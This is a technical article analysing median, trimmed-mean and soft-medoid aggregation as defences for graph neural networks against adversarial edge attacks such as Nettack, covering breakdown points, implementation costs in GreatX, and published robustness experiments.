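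A single arbitrarily large outlier among a node's neighbours is enough to break the output of these networks, so their breakdown point is not 1/2. The linear filter runs before the medians are taken, so the outlier corrupts the node's own value, which the learned combination includes. MedianGCN has a higher breakdown point because it replaces the weighted sum with the median and has no such sum before it.

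### Multiplying by the matrix before or after

Unlike a weighted sum, a median depends on whether the layer multiplies by the trained matrix $W$ before or after it combines neighbours.

Suppose a node has three inputs, the vocabulary has three words, and each paper contains a different word. The feature vectors are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Let $W$ have a single column that gives each word a weight of 1.

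- If the layer multiplies first, each paper gets the value 1, and the median is 1.
- If it takes the median first, each word is missing from two of the three papers, so the median is (0,0,0). Multiplying by $W$ gives 0.

The mean gives 1 either way.

Chen and colleagues write their layer as aggregating first and then multiplying by $W$. On raw word features, this would leave many nodes with almost no features after the first layer, because a word would survive intact only if it occurred in more than half of the inputs, such as three papers out of five, and most words are missing from most papers. The owner of their code repository also wrote a median layer for a larger library, GreatX, and the code for that layer, *Source code for graphwar.nn.layers.median_conv*, multiplies by $W$ first. The published experiments presumably did the same.

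Multiplying first also takes much less computation. On Cora, the first layer then computes 64 medians per node instead of 1,433. The breakdown point is 1/2 in either order, because the proof holds for any numbers the layer sorts.

For the nonlinear function, the roles of mean and median are reversed. Setting negative numbers to zero never puts a larger value below a smaller one, so the middle value of an odd-sized set stays in the middle. Applying the function before or after the median therefore gives the same result, which is not true of a mean.

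### Edge weights

The median formula includes neither the GCN's degree-based weights nor weights that come with the data, such as the strength of a link. By default, the GreatX layer ignores both. If a user passes edge weights, the step that adds self-loops discards them without a warning. Degree-based weighting is an option that the documentation lists as on by default, but it is off in the code.

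With the option on, the layer multiplies each neighbour's vector by its weight and then takes the median of the products, which is different from a weighted median. If the five clean inputs of the example all have $d=5$, each weight is 1/5, so the weighted sum is 1.0 but the median of the products is 0.2. At a hub with 100 inputs, all with $d=100$, the median of the products would be about a hundredth of a typical input. The sum is larger because it adds all the small products, whereas the median is just one of them or the average of two.

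In their longer paper, Ruiz and colleagues mention a more traditional alternative, repeating each value a number of times proportional to its weight before taking the median, but leave its analysis to others. This weighted median breaks once the false inputs hold half of the total weight, even if they are fewer than half of the inputs. GCN weights are larger for neighbours with few edges of their own, and an attacker can choose such nodes as false neighbours. If the clean inputs have $d=5$ and each false neighbour had only one neighbour before the attack, four false neighbours outweigh five clean inputs, whereas breaking the unweighted median would take five.

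### Sets with an even number of inputs

Papers and libraries also define the median of an even-sized set differently. Chen and colleagues average the two middle values, and Ruiz and colleagues take the upper one. PyTorch's *torch.median*, which GreatX uses, returns the lower one, as does PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.aggr.MedianAggregation*. With one outlier in the example, the three conventions give 0.95, 1.0 and 0.9, respectively.

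The breakdown point is 1/2 in each case, but the choice still matters in small neighbourhoods. A paper with one neighbour has two inputs, its own vector and its neighbour's. GreatX takes the lower of the two values in each entry, whereas the formula would average them. The same choice makes outputs somewhat low for all even-sized sets of inputs, but not for odd-sized ones. The layer adds a trainable constant to each entry after the median, but the constant cannot correct for this difference because it is the same for every node.

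This convention also weakens the equivalence between the two models. A trimmed mean with $\alpha=0.45$ averages the two middle values of a set of six, as the formula for the median does, but PyTorch's median returns only the lower one. With PyTorch's function, the two models therefore agree exactly on odd-sized sets of up to nine inputs and differ slightly on even-sized sets. PyTorch's quantile function computes the midpoint and can be used to follow the published formula.

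### Which inputs training can learn from

Training adjusts $W$ using the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each number in the network. In a plain mean of five inputs, each input receives a fifth of the gradient. In a median, the input that supplies the median receives all of it. Ruiz and colleagues derive this for their median layers, and a PyTorch forum thread, *Backward function of median*, describes the library's gradient the same way. With the formula of Chen and colleagues, the two middle values of an even-sized set would each receive half. In a trimmed mean, the $n-2k$ remaining values receive equal shares.

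The layer selects the median separately for each entry, so few neighbours are left out entirely. With 64 entries and five inputs, a node supplies the median for about 13 entries on average. But each column of $W$ produces one entry, and at a given node it is trained on the word list of one paper, whereas with a mean it would be trained on the average word list of all five. This makes the training signal noisier. It also limits how much a false neighbour can influence training in a poisoning attack, because values that stay at the extremes never get a gradient through that node.

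Experiments by Ruiz and colleagues show that networks with medians can learn well despite sparse gradients. Sparse gradients are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who uses gradients to choose edges. If a missing edge would add a value far from the middle, a slight change in that value does not affect the median, so the gradient is zero. Related differentiable aggregators, such as the Soft Medoid of Geisler and colleagues, avoid this by giving every input some weight.

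### Sorting, padding and memory

Neighbourhoods differ in size, which makes medians awkward on graphics processors, since these work best on regular arrays. GreatX handles this as follows:

1. Sort the list of edges by receiving node, so that the inputs of each node are next to each other.
2. Copy the vector of the sending node for every edge.
3. Arrange the copies in a three-dimensional array with one row per node, one slot per input and one layer per vector entry. Every row has as many slots as the largest neighbourhood, and zeros fill the unused ones.
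4. For each neighbourhood size that occurs in the graph, take the rows of that size, cut off the padding and compute all their medians in one call.

The grouping in the last step keeps the padding zeros out of the medians. It requires one call for every distinct size, and a graph with very uneven degrees has many of them.

In theory the extra time is small. Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, put the cost of one median layer with sorting at

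$$O\big((N+|E|)\log(d_{\max}+1)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $|E|$ the number of edges and $d_{\max}$ the largest degree without the self-loop. A mean needs $O(N+|E|)$. The logarithm is small for a handful of neighbours, and one can avoid it altogether, because there are algorithms that find a median in linear time without a full sort.

In practice the difference was larger. Zhu and Lan propose aggregating with the expectile, a kind of mean that weights values above the result differently from those below it. Their model computes it by repeated averaging, with three passes over the edges in each layer. They measured training times on thirteen graphs, and MedianGCN was substantially slower than their model on most of them. The gap was especially wide on larger graphs such as Pubmed. These are total times with early stopping, so they depend on how many rounds of training each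 model needed as well as how long each round took. It is therefore unclear how much of the delay comes from the median itself.

MedianGCN ran out of memory on one of the thirteen graphs, "questions", using a graphics processor with 48 GB. The graph has 48,921 nodes and 153,540 edges, with an average degree of only 6.28, and the ordinary GCN ran on it without trouble.

The padding is a likely cause, if Zhu and Lan used an implementation like the one in GreatX. The graph has about 356,000 inputs to aggregate, counting both directions of each edge and the self-loops. With 128 hidden units (one of the two sizes that Zhu and Lan tried) and four bytes per number, the inputs take up about 180 MB. The padded array is far larger, because every node gets as many slots as the node with the most inputs. If one node had 1,000 inputs, all 48,921 rows would need 1,000 slots and the array would take up 25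 GB. Its gradient would take up another 25 GB, and together they would exceed the 48 GB.

MedianGCN ran on "squirrel", which has more edges than "questions" but only 5,201 nodes. This fits the explanation, because memory for padding grows with the number of nodes times the largest degree. A big sparse graph with one large hub therefore needs more memory than a small dense one. GMGCN, which learns a different kind of nonlinear aggregation, also ran out of memory on "questions", so the problem is not limited to medians. It comes from the implementation, and one that stored the inputs without padding would need far less memory.

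Later versions of GreatX can approximate the median by sampling. For each node, the layer draws a fixed number of inputs at random, with replacement, and takes their median. That number is the average neighbourhood size, rounded down. According to the GreatX documentation, this is much faster and more scalable than the exact median.

Sampling, however, loses the guarantee. In Cora the layer would draw five inputs per node. If a node has five clean inputs and one false one, the exact median is safe, but there is a 3.5% chance that the false neighbour fills at least three of the five draws and so determines every entry of the output. For a paper with a single true neighbour, where the false one is a third of the inputs, the chance is 21%. In the worst case, a single added edge can break the sampled median, as it can the mean.

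## What a high breakdown point leaves unprotected

The median's breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees only that, while clean inputs outnumber false ones, each entry of the output stays between the smallest and largest clean values of that entry, which is not enough to ensure a correct prediction. There are four objections to treating this guarantee as a defence, and later work has at least partly answered each one.

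### A limited shift can still change the class

Suppose that positive values of an entry indicate the correct topic, and that a node's five clean inputs are −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Their median is 0.2. An attacker adds one false neighbour with a large negative value. The two middle values are now −0.5 and 0.2, so the median is their average, −0.15. The median has moved by only 0.35, and a false value a thousand times larger in magnitude would move it no further, but it is now negative and no longer indicates the correct topic.

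Even an ordinary value from the false neighbour can flip the sign of this median. Any value below −0.2 makes it negative, and −0.2 is well inside the range of the clean inputs. The plain mean of the same inputs is 0.06 and turns negative only if the false value is below −0.3, so ordinary values flip the median slightly more easily than the mean.

For an odd number of inputs, the median has the same sign as the majority. Here three clean inputs are positive and two are negative. Adding two false negative inputs always makes the median negative, while adding one produces a tie, and the sign then depends on the two middle values. If all five clean inputs had been positive, the attacker would have needed to add at least five. The breakdown point is 1/2 in both neighbourhoods, so it doesn't distinguish a unanimous neighbourhood from a split one.

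An attacker who can change edges anywhere in the graph can slightly shift the vectors of all the target's neighbours before the second layer aggregates them. None of the target's inputs at that layer is then clean, so a guarantee based on the range of the clean inputs no longer applies. The output is still finite, but that is a much weaker guarantee.

The reply is that limiting how far the aggregate can shift helps even when it doesn't guarantee the same prediction. If the clean inputs are close together and far from the decision boundary, the median hardly moves and the class stays the same. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) accept the objection in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, where they call the breakdown point a well-established indicator that "does not prove adversarial robustness".

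They also measured the shift in the aggregated vectors inside a trained network, under an attack that could change up to a quarter of the edges. The shift was about 20% smaller with their robust aggregation, the Soft Median, than with the GCN's weighted sum. This reduction is useful but modest, given that the two aggregations have breakdown points at opposite ends of the scale. An older aggregation, the Soft Medoid, reduced the shift further but was not consistently more accurate under attack, so a smaller shift does not necessarily mean fewer wrong predictions.

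### Nodes with few neighbours

The median breaks once there are as many false neighbours as clean inputs, so two added edges are enough to break it at a paper with one neighbour. Nettack's usual budget, the degree plus two, exceeds the number of clean inputs at every node, so a direct attack that uses it all on new edges can always break the median.

Geisler and colleagues raised a second problem in 2020. They suspected that a robust estimator with only a few data points has trouble telling clean inputs from outliers, even when fewer than half of the inputs are outliers.

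Their remedy is to give each node more inputs. Graph diffusion convolution (GDC) replaces the graph's edges with weighted links to a wider neighbourhood. One common version uses personalised PageRank:

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of edges, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 (not the trimming fraction). A random walk starts at node $v$. At each step it stops with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. $\Pi_{vu}$ is the probability that the walk stops at $u$, and it is used as the weight of $u$ in the aggregation for $v$. Geisler and colleagues used $\alpha=0.15$ and kept the 64 largest weights per node on Cora-ML and Citeseer, and the 32 largest on Pubmed.

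If a paper's only neighbour is a hub with three other neighbours, and those three have no further links, diffusion gives the paper five inputs instead of two. The paper itself has a weight of 0.25, the hub has 0.46, and the hub's other neighbours have about 0.10 each.

However, diffusion also multiplies the false inputs, because a false neighbour brings in its own neighbours. Suppose the attacker links the paper to two more hubs of the same kind, each with three other neighbours. The walk now spends equal time on each of the three hubs and its other neighbours. The two false hubs and their other neighbours hold 50.2% of the weight, so two false edges are just enough to break a weighted median, as two were without diffusion.

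So diffusion doesn't necessarily raise the number of edges an attacker needs. Its benefit must come at least partly from more points to compare, as the hypothesis about small samples suggests. In the 2020 paper's certificates, diffusion alone helped little, but together with the Soft Medoid it improved the robustness of low-degree nodes up to eightfold over a GCN.

On Cora-ML, adding diffusion to the Soft Medoid increased the time for one round of training from 41 to 211 milliseconds, compared with an increase from 5 to 7 for the ordinary GCN.

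PPRGo, a network for very large graphs that Geisler and colleagues adopted in 2021, uses the same kind of weights differently. It computes a vector for each node from that node's own features, then aggregates these vectors once. Because it aggregates only once, damage from a false neighbour cannot spread through further layers of aggregation.

The problem is less severe in Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes that the 2021 paper also uses. Its average degree is 50.5, so an average node has more than ten times as many inputs as one in Cora, and an attacker would need to add about 52 false edges to break its median.

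### Entries that vary together

The coordinate-wise median aggregates each entry separately. In the last layer, however, each entry is the score of one class, and the prediction depends only on the differences between scores.

In this example, each input has two scores, the first for the right topic and the second for a wrong topic. The clean inputs are (1, 0.2), (2, 1.2), (3, 2.2), (4, 3.2) and (5, 4.2). In all five, the score for the right topic is higher by 0.8. The false neighbour is (1, 4.2). Each of its scores also occurs among the clean inputs, so only the combination is unusual.

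- The median of the first score falls from 3.0 to 2.5.
- The median of the second rises from 2.2 to 2.7.
- The lead of the right topic changes from 0.8 to −0.2, so the prediction is wrong.

The plain mean of the same six inputs still favours the right topic, by 0.13. The median no longer does, although only one of the six neighbours is false and all the clean ones favour the right topic. Each of the two medians stayed within the range of its clean values, as the breakdown point guarantees. The difference between them fell outside the range of the clean differences, because theorems about single entries don't cover differences between entries.

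The result also depends on the choice of axes. The coordinate-wise median of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (0, 0), but rotating the axes by 45 degrees, taking the median and rotating back gives (1, 1). This is a serious defect for positions on a map, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. It is less serious in a GNN, because the nonlinear function already treats each entry separately and training adjusts the matrix $W$, and with it the axes, to suit the layer.

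A third complaint is that the error grows with the number of entries $d$. If the clean entries are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a sixth of all inputs lie far out on the negative side in every entry, the median of each entry shifts by about 0.25. The whole shift then has length $0.25\sqrt d$, or 2.0 for a vector with 64 entries. The clean inputs' distances from their centre grow at the same rate, so the relative shift is no larger than with one entry. Still, given enough data, some estimators for high-dimensional data have errors that hardly grow with $d$.

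Each aggregation in a GNN has too few inputs for an estimator designed for high dimensions to work well. Five inputs with 64 entries each give very little information about which directions of variation are normal. Geisler and colleagues tried such an estimator and found that it filtered out few of the false edges, perhaps for this reason.

### The Medoid and its softer relatives

The 2020 paper calls for an estimator that is robust, fast and differentiable, so that a network can learn through it. It rejects two candidates as too slow for an operation that every layer repeats at every node. One is the minimum regularised covariance determinant, which takes account of how entries vary together. The other is a coordinate-wise median built on soft sorting, a smooth approximation of sorting that passes gradients to all inputs. The paper reports no weakness in the soft-sorted median's robustness.

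They started instead from the Medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$t_{\text{Medoid}}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-y\rVert .$$

If $y$ can be any point in space, the same formula defines the geometric median, also called the L1-estimator. The Medoid and the geometric median both use distances between whole vectors, so rotating the axes rotates the result. In the example with two scores, the Medoid is (3, 2.2) before and after the attack, and the correct topic keeps its lead of 0.8.

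The error of these estimators also grows with dimension. In the normal example, the clean inputs lie about $\sqrt d$ from their centre. If a sixth of the inputs are false and all lie far off in one direction, the geometric median moves by about $0.2\sqrt d$. That is 1.6 for 64 entries, only somewhat better than 2.0. The Medoid must also return one of the inputs, and with 64 entries even a clean input is about 8 standard deviations from the centre that an average would estimate. The Medoid discards the information from all the other neighbours and, like the ordinary median, passes a gradient only to the inputs it selects.

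The Soft Medoid replaces the choice of one input with a weighted average:

$$t_{\text{SM}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\big)} .$$

Inputs closer to the others get larger weights. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. As $T$ approaches zero, the output approaches the Medoid, and as $T$ goes to infinity, it approaches the plain mean. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the inputs.

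The table applies it to the clean values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 with one false neighbour at −5.

| Temperature $T$ | Weight of the false neighbour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.18 |
| infinite (plain mean) | 16.7% | 0.00 |

Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has the best possible breakdown point, 1/2 for large samples, at every finite temperature. The idea of the proof is simple in a special case:

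1. Put all $n$ clean inputs at the origin and all $m$ false ones at a single point at distance $p$. Concentrating the false inputs is the worst case.
2. The total distance from a false input to all the others is $np$, because only the clean inputs are away from it. For a clean input the total is $mp$.
3. The weight of a false input divided by that of a clean one is therefore $\exp(-(n-m)p/T)$.
4. If $n>m$, this ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, while the false value itself grows only in proportion to $p$. Their product goes to zero, so infinitely distant outliers have no effect.
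5. If $m=n$, the ratio is 1 at any distance, and the output goes to infinity with $p$.

The full proof allows the clean inputs to be anywhere.

The Soft Medoid's breakdown point does not depend on the temperature $T$, so it may mean little in practice. In the special case, false inputs do the most damage at a distance of roughly $T/(n-m)$, where they are far enough away to matter but still have some weight. The largest possible shift is exactly proportional to $T$. For five clean inputs and one false one, it is about $0.017\,T$, which is negligible at $T=1$ but 1.7 at $T=100$. At $T=10^6$, the breakdown point is still 1/2, but the Soft Medoid is effectively a plain mean for any values that occur in a network.

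The experiments show that two networks can have breakdown points at opposite extremes and be about equally fragile. At a temperature of $T=50$, a GCN with the Soft Medoid had a certificate score of 1.86, against 1.84 for an ordinary GCN. The useful temperatures were between 0.2 and 1. Below 0.2 robustness fell again, probably because the layer then used only one input. Geisler and colleagues also observed that as robustness to changed edges increased, robustness to changed node features decreased, which the breakdown argument does not consider.

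The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of inputs, 2,016 distances for 64 inputs. The Soft Median, from 2021, needs only 64. It takes the coordinate-wise median $\bar x$ as a reference point and weights each input by its distance from there:

$$t_{\text{SMed}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ compensates for distances growing with the number of entries. For vectors with one entry, the formula closely resembles soft sorting, the idea that was too slow in 2020, but it needs less computation.

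Its breakdown point is also 1/2 for large samples, and the proof is shorter. As long as fewer than half the inputs are false, every entry of $\bar x$ stays within the range of the clean inputs. If a false input goes to infinity, its distance from $\bar x$ does too, and its weight falls to zero faster than its value grows.

The Soft Median averages whole vectors, so it avoids most of the problem caused by treating each entry separately. In the example with two scores, the right topic still leads by 0.29 at $T=1$ and by 0.78 at $T=0.2$. Some of the problem remains because $\bar x$ still depends on the choice of axes and the false neighbour has already shifted it.

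### When the inputs have unequal weights

The GCN's degree-based weights and the weights from diffusion both have to enter these formulas. Geisler and colleagues insert them in two places. Let $a_i$ be the weight of input $i$ in the graph. Then

$$t_{\text{WSM}}(X)=c\sum_{i=1}^n s_i a_i x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{j}a_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\Big).$$

The $a_j$ in the exponent give inputs with larger weights more influence over what counts as central. The $a_i$ in the sum make the formula approach the GCN's weighted sum, instead of a plain mean, at high temperatures. The constant $c$ restores the total weight that the GCN would use.

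The breakdown condition then changes from a count to a comparison of weights. The output stays finite as long as

$$\sum_{\text{false}}a_i<\sum_{\text{clean}}a_i .$$

This is because, as with a weighted median, each input counts as a number of copies proportional to its weight, and the ordinary condition applies to the copies.

This can make a node much easier to break. Consider a paper that cites four well-known works, each with 25 inputs of its own. The attacker links it to papers that had only one neighbour before. After three such edges the GCN's weights are as follows:

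| Input | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The paper itself | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Four well-known works | 0.071 | 0.283 |
| Three false neighbours | 0.204 | 0.612 |

The five clean inputs have a total weight of 0.408, so three false neighbours outweigh them. With equal weights, the attacker would have needed five. An attacker who could use only hubs as false neighbours would need more than five.

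### Each outlier adds some bias

Even when the clean inputs have most of the weight, each additional false input increases the damage. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, explain this by what each estimator minimises. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the inputs. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median minimise sums of unsquared distances, and the paper calls such estimators $\ell_1$-based.

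Each input can be thought of as pulling on the estimate with a force equal to the slope of its distance term. The mean uses squared distance, whose slope grows with distance, so one remote input can move the mean arbitrarily far. The median uses plain distance, whose slope is always 1, so a remote input pulls no harder than a near one, but its pull never fades. When several false inputs pull the same way, the median moves until enough clean inputs pull the other way to balance them.

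Hou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated points in two dimensions. The clean points are normally distributed around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers form a tight cluster around (8, 8). They plotted the estimates for three shares of outliers. For large samples, one can calculate the distances from the true centre:

| Share of outliers | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
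| 15% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 45% | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The geometric median is better throughout, but its error grows faster than the share of outliers, with three times as many outliers causing more than six times the shift.

The paper applies the same analysis to the Soft Median, the Soft Medoid and two networks with quite different designs, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN. The last two penalise differences between linked nodes across the whole graph, again using a plain distance. This would explain why the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were about equally robust in the paper's tests. In most cases, attacks computed on one $\ell_1$-based network were also the most damaging to the others.

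The analogy is looser for the Soft Median than for the others. Its weights fall exponentially with distance, so a remote neighbour has almost no direct effect on the output and acts mainly through the reference point $\bar x$, which shifts with each outlier just as an ordinary median does.

### A penalty that levels off

The remedy in the same paper is a penalty whose slope falls to zero. Statisticians know it as the minimax concave penalty. For a distance $y$ and a threshold $\gamma$ it is

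$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y<\gamma\\[6pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y\ge\gamma .\end{cases}$$

For small distances $y$, the penalty is approximately equal to the distance itself. Its slope is $1-y/\gamma$, so a point has less influence on the estimate the farther away it is, and none once its distance reaches $\gamma$. In the simulation, the estimate stayed close to the true centre at all three proportions of outliers.

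The network built on this penalty, called RUNG, first computes a vector $f_i^{(0)}$ for each node from its own features. It then looks for vectors $f_i$ that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma\left(\left\lVert\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert\right)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2 .$$

The first part draws linked nodes together, and the second keeps each node near its own features. Each layer carries out one step of the minimisation, and the experiments used ten layers. In each step, an edge whose ends differ by $y$ gets the extra weight

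$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac1y-\frac1\gamma\Big),$$

so the layer simply ignores edges with differences of $\gamma$ or more. With a squared distance as the penalty and $\lambda=0$, the same step is the GCN's weighted sum.

"Unbiased" overstates what RUNG achieves, because a false neighbour closer than $\gamma$ still pulls the aggregate towards it. Attackers can also adapt: when Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG directly, the attack concentrated on edges between nodes with similar vectors. The first example in this section has no outlier for a threshold to remove, since a false value just below −0.2 was enough to flip the median.

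The concave penalty can also break down with fewer false neighbours than the median. For example, suppose the clean values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, $\gamma=1$, and four false neighbours are at exactly −5. An estimate of 1.0 has a total penalty of 2.55, with 0.55 from the clean inputs and 2.0 from the false ones. An estimate of −5 has a total penalty of 2.5, all from the clean inputs, so it is the best solution, whereas the median withstands four false neighbours. The penalty is lower at −5 because the false values are identical, while the small differences among the clean values add 0.55 to the penalty at 1.0.

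In practice, an iterative method that starts near the clean values would probably stay there, because inputs beyond the threshold don't affect its steps. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the steps never increase the sum, not that they reach its minimum, so the starting point matters. In RUNG, the starting point comes from the node's own features, which an attacker who changes only edges cannot change.

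This also gives RUNG a way around the ceiling of 1/2. The proof of that ceiling treats all inputs alike, but the second part of RUNG's sum gives the node's own features a special role, so the network can fall back on them if every neighbour looks suspicious. RUNG's results under attacks tailored to each model fit this explanation. On Cora-ML, when the attack budget rose from 100% to 150% of the target's degree, the Soft Median network's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 8.0%, but RUNG's fell only from 70.7% to 69.3%. For most nodes, false neighbours begin to outnumber clean inputs between those two budgets.

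The threshold $\gamma$ has to suit the graph. A large $\gamma$ makes RUNG behave like an $\ell_1$-based network, and a small one removes more genuine edges along with the false ones. Removing edges between dissimilar nodes is reasonable on a homophilous graph but could remove the informative edges on a heterophilous one. Hou and colleagues tested mainly homophilous graphs.

### What remains of the argument

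The main mathematical argument for median aggregation still holds, since the median has the highest breakdown point and the weighted mean has the lowest. But when the inputs have unequal weights, the median's guarantee depends on the total weight of the false inputs, not how many there are.

False neighbours are only sometimes outliers. Extreme values are an attacker's best choice against a mean, but against an aggregation that discards them, the attacker does better with values that are ordinary in each entry, or ordinary as a whole vector. A defence that relies on visible outliers then has few to detect.

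An aggregation with a higher breakdown point does not always make a network more robust. The Soft Medoid at a high temperature is a counterexample. A narrower, defensible claim is that a robust aggregation protects a prediction if the false inputs have less than half of the weight and the shift they can still cause is smaller than the lead of the right class. Experiments are needed to determine whether real neighbourhoods meet these conditions often enough to matter.

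## Robustness measured with attacks not aimed at the defence

Experiments are needed to show whether real neighbourhoods are favourable enough for the median to help. Chen and colleagues ran the first ones on MedianGCN and TrimmedGCN, using Nettack as the attack. They picked 1,000 papers at random from the test set of each citation graph. They attacked each paper after training, directly and indirectly, with budgets of one to five edges, and averaged the results of five runs.

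Chen and colleagues compared the two networks with four others: the ordinary GCN, RGCN, the Jaccard defence and SimPGCN. RGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector, and weights each neighbour according to its variance. The Jaccard defence is a GCN that first deletes the edges between papers with no words in common. SimPGCN balances the graph's edges against the similarity of the papers' features. They did not include the Soft Medoid, although they describe it as close to their own method.

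### A score out of 15

Let $p_q$ be a model's accuracy on the attacked papers when the budget is $q$ edges. Chen and colleagues combine the five accuracies into one score,

$$\sum_{q=1}^{5} q\,p_q ,$$

which is 15 for a model that is always right. Dividing the score by 15 gives a weighted average accuracy in which a budget of five edges counts five times as much as a budget of one.

| Graph | Attack | GCN | RGCN | Jaccard | SimPGCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
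|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | direct | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | direct | 2.95 | 3.03 | 4.32 | 2.97 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | direct | 1.98 | 2.02 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Pubmed | direct | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Cora | indirect | 9.50 | 10.11 | 10.79 | 11.27 | 11.53 | 11.52 |
| Cora-ML | indirect | 10.08 | 10.30 | 10.13 | 11.37 | 11.55 | 11.62 |
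| Citeseer | indirect | 7.81 | 9.11 | 8.71 | 9.44 | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| Pubmed | indirect | 9.12 | 10.13 | 9.37 | 12.46 | 11.79 | 11.89 |

Under direct attack, replacing the weighted mean with the median raises the weighted accuracy on Cora from about 14% to 31%. On Cora-ML it rises from 20% to 38%, on Citeseer from 13% to 24%, and on Pubmed from 8% to 25%. These are large improvements over the GCN, but the median network is still wrong about most of the papers. (The practical ceiling is a little below 15. On Cora it is about 13, because the models misclassify roughly 13% of papers without any attack.)

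A single score does not show how accuracy falls as the budget grows, but it does bound the accuracy at some budgets. If more edges always do more harm, the median's accuracy on Cora with five changed edges was at most 31%. Its accuracy with three or more changed edges cannot have been negligible, because even if one or two edges had done no damage, those budgets would have contributed only about 2.6 of the 4.59 points.

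Chen and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of edges the attack could change. With one changed edge, the median and the trimmed mean were more accurate than every baseline on every graph. With two, the GCN's accuracy dropped quickly, while the accuracy of the median and the trimmed mean fell much less. This is expected from the breakdown point, since one false neighbour can never make up half of a node's inputs.

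But budgets of three to five edges make up 80% of the score, and three false neighbours are enough to break the median at any paper with only one or two true neighbours. Such papers make up 36% of Cora and 63% of Pubmed, according to *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

The Jaccard defence keeps the GCN's weighted mean, which has the lowest possible breakdown point, yet it achieved about 70% of the median's gain over the GCN on Cora and Citeseer, half of it on Cora-ML and 39% on Pubmed. Chen and colleagues take the defence's success as evidence that false neighbours are outliers, which seems right. If so, deleting edges can also deal with them, without changing the aggregation.

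Indirect attacks did far less damage to every model than direct attacks did. The median raised the GCN's weighted accuracy from 63% to 77% on Cora and from 61% to 79% on Pubmed. SimPGCN reached 83% on Pubmed, but its lead of 0.01 points over the median on Citeseer is well within the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues attribute SimPGCN's performance to its use of feature similarity, which an attacker who changes only edges cannot alter. Feature similarity helped little under direct attack on Cora and Cora-ML, where SimPGCN scored about the same as the GCN.

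### Where the false edges came from

Chen and colleagues write that they ran Nettack "on all models" with its default settings, and they do not name the model on which it chose its edges. The algorithm itself leaves little doubt, because Nettack computes its scores on a linear GCN. As Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, explain, the two layers then collapse into a single matrix product,

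$$A^2XW,$$

where $A$ holds the graph's edges, with the GCN's weights, and $X$ the papers' features. A median is not a matrix product, so standard Nettack has no way of computing what an edge would do to MedianGCN. The edges almost certainly came from a linear GCN, which makes the experiment a transfer attack on every other model in the table, and a close match only for the GCN.

This matters because an attack computed on a GCN exploits the GCN's particular weaknesses. Li and colleagues worked out which new edge looks best to such an attack. Take a one-layer GCN and a target $u$ whose right class is $y$. Let $Z_{u,c}$ be the probability that the model currently gives to class $c$ for the target, $s_{v,c}$ the score that the features of a candidate neighbour $v$ give to class $c$, and $d_v$ the number of inputs of $v$. The attack prefers the candidate with the largest value of

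$$\frac{\sum_c Z_{u,c}\,s_{v,c}-s_{v,y}}{\sqrt{d_v}} .$$

(The published statement has $Z_{v,c}$ where the derivation gives $Z_{u,c}$.) The numerator is large if the candidate's features are evidence against the correct class. The denominator comes from the GCN's degree-based weights and favours candidates with few neighbours.

These attacks therefore often connect different targets to the same few papers. When Li and colleagues ran three attacks of this kind against many targets, the 50 most popular false neighbours accounted for nearly 90% of all choices on Cora and 80% on Pubmed. Most of the popular choices had at most two neighbours of their own.

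A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. MedianGCN ignores degree-based weights, so a false neighbour with few edges has no more influence on it than a hub does. Choosing a less misleading paper because it has few edges can therefore strengthen an attack on a GCN, but it weakens the attack against MedianGCN.

Chen and colleagues made two changes to the GCN's aggregation, taking a median and dropping the weights. They argue that the aggregation must explain the gain because nothing else differs between the GCN and MedianGCN, but they did not test a plain, unweighted mean. It is therefore unknown how much of the measured improvement a plain mean would have achieved. In the earlier example, one false neighbour was enough to turn the GCN's output negative, while the plain mean needed two. A plain mean would probably have achieved a noticeable part of the improvement with one false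 edge and much less with several.

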